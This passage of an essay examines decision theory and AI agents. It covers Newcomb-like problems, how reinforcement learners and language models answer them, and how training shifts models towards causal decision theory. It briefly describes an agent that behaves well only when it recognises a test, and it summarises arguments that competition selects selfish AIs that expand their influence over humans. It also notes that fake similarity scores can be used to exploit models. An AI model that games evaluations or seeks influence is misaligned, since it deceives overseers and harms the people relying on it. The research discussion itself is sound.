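| Transparent Newcomb problem | leaving the small box averages $990,010, taking both averages $11,000 | with both boxes full, taking both brings $1,001,000, leaving the small one brings $1,000,000 |
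| XOR blackmail | refusers lose $10,000 on average, payers lose $10,990 | with the letter in hand, payers lose $1,000, refusers lose $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent who receives the letter can truthfully say that nearly everyone who refused to pay after receiving it was ruined. A CDT agent can truthfully say that people who would refuse have termites just as often as people who would pay, and keep their $1,000. To say which agent did better, we must choose between these comparisons, and the theories disagree about which to use.

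Greene accepts that the comparison needs a choice of this kind and tries to justify one. He likens the decision theorist to a pharmacist who gives people a drug and measures the effect. The experimenter has to choose what to vary.

| What varies | Treatment of the prediction | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | held fixed | take both | take both |
| The act | left free, unless the agent can already see the result | take one | take both |
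| The decision theory the agent uses | changes with the theory | take one | take one |

On this view, a causal theorist can recommend taking one box and still reason about causes, because having a certain decision theory causes the predictor to fill the box. Greene favours the bottom row and calls theories that suit it "success-first". He takes encouragement from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so they should win half the time. In fact, most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification.

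This clarifies what the parties disagree about, but the experiments can't determine which row to use. Greene's experiments are also thought experiments, whose results follow from the description of the problem. We can work out that one-boxers get rich when the predictor is accurate without observing any predictor.

Greene's method also differs from selection in how it treats error. Greene wants to judge choices by the agent's own beliefs, so he imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and asks how the agent would fare there. Suppose a man leaves $1,000 in a glass box because he has good but misleading evidence that the owner is a predictor. He does well by Greene's method, but selection would depend on his actual payoff, which is $1,000 lower than if he had taken the money.

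In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally that "winning" gives little guidance until someone defines it. If it means never following a plan that is certain to leave one worse off than another plan would, it rules out some behaviour but still permits a great many beliefs and policies. If it means learning by rules that approach the best possible result in the long run, those rules need unlimited attempts, and in some problems one mistake prevents any further attempts.

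Judging a decision theory by whether it wins might also mean relying on what has worked before. Trusting one's gut has a fair record in judging people, but that is no reason to trust it about the stock market. Past success is a guide only if the same mechanisms are still at work, and our beliefs about mechanisms can't ultimately rest on past success alone. Defining the winning theory as the one that makes the intuitively right choice, such as refusing a blackmailer, doesn't help either, because that measures only agreement with the intuition. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite an earlier post by Oesterheld on this point. They conclude that we need principles such as Occam's razor, which we accept because they seem right and not because they have performed well.

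One reader of *Winning isn't enough* objected that nobody thinks avoiding bad plans is enough to settle what to do. Another defended the idea of winning with the case of the transparent boxes, and argued that only outcomes that actually occur should count. That standard is sensible, but a CDT agent who already sees two full boxes has no reason to adopt it, because in his case the boxes are in fact full.

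Under selection, those who leave more copies become more common. In Oesterheld's imaginary world of near copies, cooperators multiply although no single game can show that cooperating was the better choice. But selection depends on the number of descendants, and few people would accept that as a definition of rational choice after considering Schwarz's miserable fathers, who have children and wish they didn't. Even someone who accepted it would have no descendants to count for a problem that nobody has faced.

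## How often artificial agents meet these problems, and what training has taught them

A problem that no human has faced may be routine for a computer program, because anyone who has the program can copy it, read its code, or run it in a simulation to find out what it would do. *Embedded Agency* traces Newcomb-like problems to this situation. An agent that is part of the world can think about itself as it thinks about other objects, other reasoners can think about it too, and the world may contain several rough copies of it. If AI systems multiply, the frequency f in the earlier formula could rise a great deal, though not equally for every problem.

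### What copying and inspection make common

Copying mainly affects the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) judge that the agents in a strategic interaction already commonly run on the same family of models, partly because users all choose from the few most capable ones. They did not measure how often this happens. They consider exact copies rare, because two agents would need the same trained network, numerical rounding, surrounding software and instructions. But the donation game only requires the link between two choices to exceed one third, and near copies may well meet that condition.

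Many copies that work together have no dilemma to solve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both include tests of several agents on search and programming tasks. If all the agents on a team want the same job done, a CDT agent does its share too. The dilemma appears when near copies work for different people, such as two shops whose pricing agents run on one model and would each gain by undercutting the other. (Customers might call the cooperative answer price-fixing, so a developer may have reasons to discourage it.)

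Copying may also make one-off games more common. Most people deal repeatedly with those most like them, but an AI agent that stops running when its task ends and keeps no memory of it has no later rounds to consider. If one copy reads what another has done before acting, EDT and FDT recommend different actions.

Copying an agent can produce predictors that nobody set out to build. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If a company tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which style to expect, and careful driving looks good. Once thousands of careful cars are on the road, drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take longer. The drivers are responding to the car's policy, as Newcomb's predictor responds to the player's. Bell and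 colleagues believe such situations are common when AI systems deal with others, but think most are only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond only to what it actually does.

Because artificial agents can be inspected, they should often face Parfit's hitchhiker and the looser form of the transparent Newcomb problem. Suppose a firm rents out computing time on credit. Before lending to an agent, it runs a copy of the agent a hundred times in a simulation where the agent has already used the time and could leave without paying. If this lets the firm predict with 99% accuracy whether the agent will repay, then by the earlier condition, repaying is the better policy even if the loan is worth only about 1.01 times the repayment. Human judges of character rarely come close to that accuracy.

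Several things limit how often this separates the theories. The firm may be unable to obtain the agent's program, or it may collect payment automatically, which gives every agent the same outcome. The simulation itself also changes what CDT recommends. Suppose the agent cares about its owner's real bank account, and thinks there is a probability s that it is the copy under test. If it is the copy, paying causes the firm to grant a loan worth B. If it isn't, paying costs c. A CDT agent therefore pays when

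s × B > (1 − s) × c.

When s is one half, it repays any loan worth more than the repayment, as an FDT agent does. So firms that forecast agents by simulating them make the hitchhiker problem common, but also remove much of the disagreement about it. The disagreement remains if firms forecast by reading the code without running it, or if the agent can recognise a test. Such an agent might also repay in every test and cheat everywhere else, and selection would favour it over honest agents until firms noticed.

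Counterfactual mugging will probably stay rare. A program could easily play Omega, but nobody has a commercial reason to run one, because Omega loses an average of $4,950 on each agent who would pay. The closest practical case is a group of copies in which the lucky ones help the unlucky ones without having agreed to it, but programs can usually write down such an arrangement beforehand. If someone did run Omega's game by simulation, a CDT agent who cared about the real account would pay unless it was more than 99% sure that it wasn't the simulation.

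Copying or inspecting agents doesn't affect the smoking case, which depends on a correlation that involves no prediction. XOR blackmail should also stay rare, because it needs an honest predictor with a very strange rule for sending letters. Ordinary blackmail might become more common, since someone with a stolen copy of an agent could test threats on it until one worked.

### Competition among AI systems as selection

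Meeting a problem more often affects behaviour only if something makes successful procedures more common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among AI systems does this in the full Darwinian sense. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. On his account, AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and people keep and copy features of the successful ones. He expects the systems that win this competition to be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One example is helping people to build more intelligent AIs that humans find harder to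 interpret.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum and that a process can meet them while differing greatly from natural selection in the wild. Companies borrow ideas from rival products, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers replace whole designs at once and can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility. They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

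The domestication reply convincingly answers the claim about selfishness, but it matters less here. Selfishness concerns what an agent values, and a selfish agent can follow any of the three decision theories. A breeder's choices also count as selection in the sense this argument needs, because they make some procedures more common based on their results. The number of competing procedures in AI development matters more, as does what the people choosing between them can reward.

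A million copies of one trained network count as a single variant. If twenty independently trained models compete for users, then by the 1/N rule, chance dominates unless handling some problem better improves a model's overall success by roughly 5%. Chance here includes anything unrelated to the problem that makes a model popular, such as its price. Twenty is only an illustration, but the number of leading models is certainly closer to twenty than to a million. Programs copy almost without error, which removes one of the sources of noise discussed earlier, but the small number of variants adds more noise than this removes.

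Developers, however, don't have to wait for a problem to occur. They can put it in a test and change any model that answers wrongly. They can even reward an agent for what it would do in a situation that never arises. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that runs the agent's program on an altered history in which all its past rewards are zero. At each step, the agent receives +1 if it acts as it would have after that history, and −1 otherwise.

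Training of this sort can shape behaviour even in problems that rarely occur in the world, but the behaviour then depends on which answer the developers consider right. *Approval-directed Agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. Depending on the situation, the agent's behaviour matches either its own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to work out the value of an action. Developers who test only common user requests could release a capable system with a decision-making flaw that seldom shows in normal situations.

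### What learners settle on

Bell and colleagues asked what happens if developers leave the matter to learning. Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Each agent estimates how much reward each action brings, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. They call a decision process Newcomblike if the reward depends on the action and also directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

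In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability x, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability x. A full opaque box holds 10 and the other box holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. The policy as a whole earns

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It shifts towards taking both, the predictor shifts with it, and the learner ends up with 5.

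Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a learner's estimates of each action's value become accurate, and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is at least as good as any other, given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, only Nash equilibria are ratifiable, so a learner playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself can settle only on defecting.

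Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and goes there. The traveller's best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, but a learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't do that, so it keeps switching its preferred city.

These results seem to conflict with Oesterheld's proof that an agent who repeats what has worked ends up following EDT, which would take one box. The outcome depends on what the predictor knows. If it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, then one-boxers find the box full more often, and an ordinary learner discovers this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic learners in Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's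 dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility.

If the predictor knows only the probabilities, the agent learns nothing about the box from the actual draw. The same distinction applies to copies with private dice and copies with a shared die. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, since someone who has a program's code may work out or sample its probabilities without knowing which random numbers it will use next.

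The result also depends on whether the learner keeps experimenting. If it stops trying alternatives, it can settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including taking one box. It might have tried taking both boxes only when the predictor expected that, received 5, and never tried again. Its low estimate for taking both is then a false belief about an action it no longer takes, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. So even when a problem is common, what an agent learns can depend on its learning method and early history as well as the payoffs.

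### What language models answer

Language models are trained on very large amounts of text, and much of what they know about these problems comes from what people wrote about them. In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems to test what the models had learned. According to a later forum post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the team found that models that scored higher on decision theory and on general tests were more likely to take one box.

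The dataset is now called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 537 questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing gets 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. The best models therefore understand the theories about as well as this test can measure, but their scores don't measure which theory they would act on.

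On the attitude questions, more capable models still lean towards EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of these questions, so the trend fits either theory. Members of the team behind the dataset explained, in the discussion below *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's documentation, that only a few questions resemble Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging. One of them listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that also measure other things. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the departures. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have no section on decision theory.

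The strongest models give a clearer answer when asked directly which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, an August 2026 forum post, reports tests in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. According to the commentary, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT. A model's choice among named theories may mostly reflect which of them its training text praised.

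Answers to individual problems are less orderly. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven models received the same prompt and all chose one box. The author then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, this makes taking one box worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of the three theories supports. Other models may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case one box is still better by a dollar.

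In the smoking case, every model that answered chose to smoke. Smoking and one-boxing together fit FDT, but they also fit EDT if the agent accepts the tickle defence. The test used single prompts, and the author warns that their wording may have influenced the results.

In a more systematic experiment, Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

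| Models | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | none at 0%, complete from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% of answers at a similarity of 80%, then back to none |
| GPT-4o | mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The first group behaves roughly as EDT recommends, and GPT 5.4 mini behaves as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku cooperates with a fairly similar partner but defects against an identical one, which fits no theory.

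Kundu and colleagues describe the first group using a similarity equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same strategy and nobody gains by switching if each partner would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise not switch. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, it is the strategy that would be best if everyone followed it. In the donation game, cooperation is stable once b reaches one third, the same threshold as for r. When they changed the payoffs, the models' behaviour changed roughly as the equilibrium predicts, and the match was closer when the models reasoned for longer.

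The models' written reasoning nearly always included the aim of maximising their own payoff and seldom that of helping both players. As the stated similarity rose, up to 96% of the reasoning contained the argument that similar reasoners will choose alike. If this reasoning can be trusted, at least some models cooperate for something like the reason EDT gives.

Other results suggest that the reasoning is fragile. Three models cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, so someone might get them to cooperate by presenting a high score, then exploit them. When models judged another model's similarity to themselves from its answers and reasoning, they consistently rated it as high. Models also cooperated less when the prompt presented equivalent information as a measure of difference.

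Models show this sort of inconsistency outside decision theory too. Cooper and colleagues have a separate test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other, for example whether it gives "A" at least as high a probability as "A and B". The best models still score well below the maximum on that test, although they score almost the maximum on the DTBench questions about what the theories recommend.

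### When the payoffs are real

The payoffs in those experiments were numbers in a prompt, and the model was the same afterwards whatever it chose, but in reinforcement learning the scores change the model. The August 2026 post describes using reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma. The model played against another instance of itself, and cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other player 2.

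For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. The training program scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then strengthened answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator faces seven other cooperators and averages 7 × 2/15 − 1 = −0.07, while a defector faces eight and averages 8 × 2/15 = 1.07. Defection therefore spreads, as it does in the replicator dynamics when players meet at random.

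The group's average score equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls towards 0 as training continues. A developer who compared finished models by total score would prefer one that always cooperates with itself, which scores 1 point a game, to one that always defects, which scores 0. In this game, selection among answers during training and selection among finished models therefore favour opposite behaviour.

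Training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. In a sample of 1,000 answers, it became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The number of times Kimi agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational rose from 0 out of 20 before training to 18 out of 20 afterwards.

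This supports the objection that rules learned in common problems carry over to rare ones, since the model had trained on only one kind of problem. But the carry-over was uneven, since the model's answer about the twin prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the question mentioned the forum LessWrong. LessWrong users typically recommend cooperating in that problem, yet the trained model still denied, 20 times out of 20, that the forum recommends irrational behaviour there.

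The models' earlier answers predicted their behaviour poorly once scores counted. One commenter who favours FDT thought that it, too, should probably recommend defecting in this setting. If so, the training may have taught the model to defect for a reason that several theories share, and the shift towards CDT may come from text it had read that associates CDT with defection.

The experiment was designed to make the effect as easy to observe as possible, and according to the post, companies are very unlikely to train their models on twin dilemmas in this form. Training in which many agents interact more generally could have a similar effect on a larger scale, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier. Developers might also easily reverse the effect by training a model directly to have the attitudes they want.
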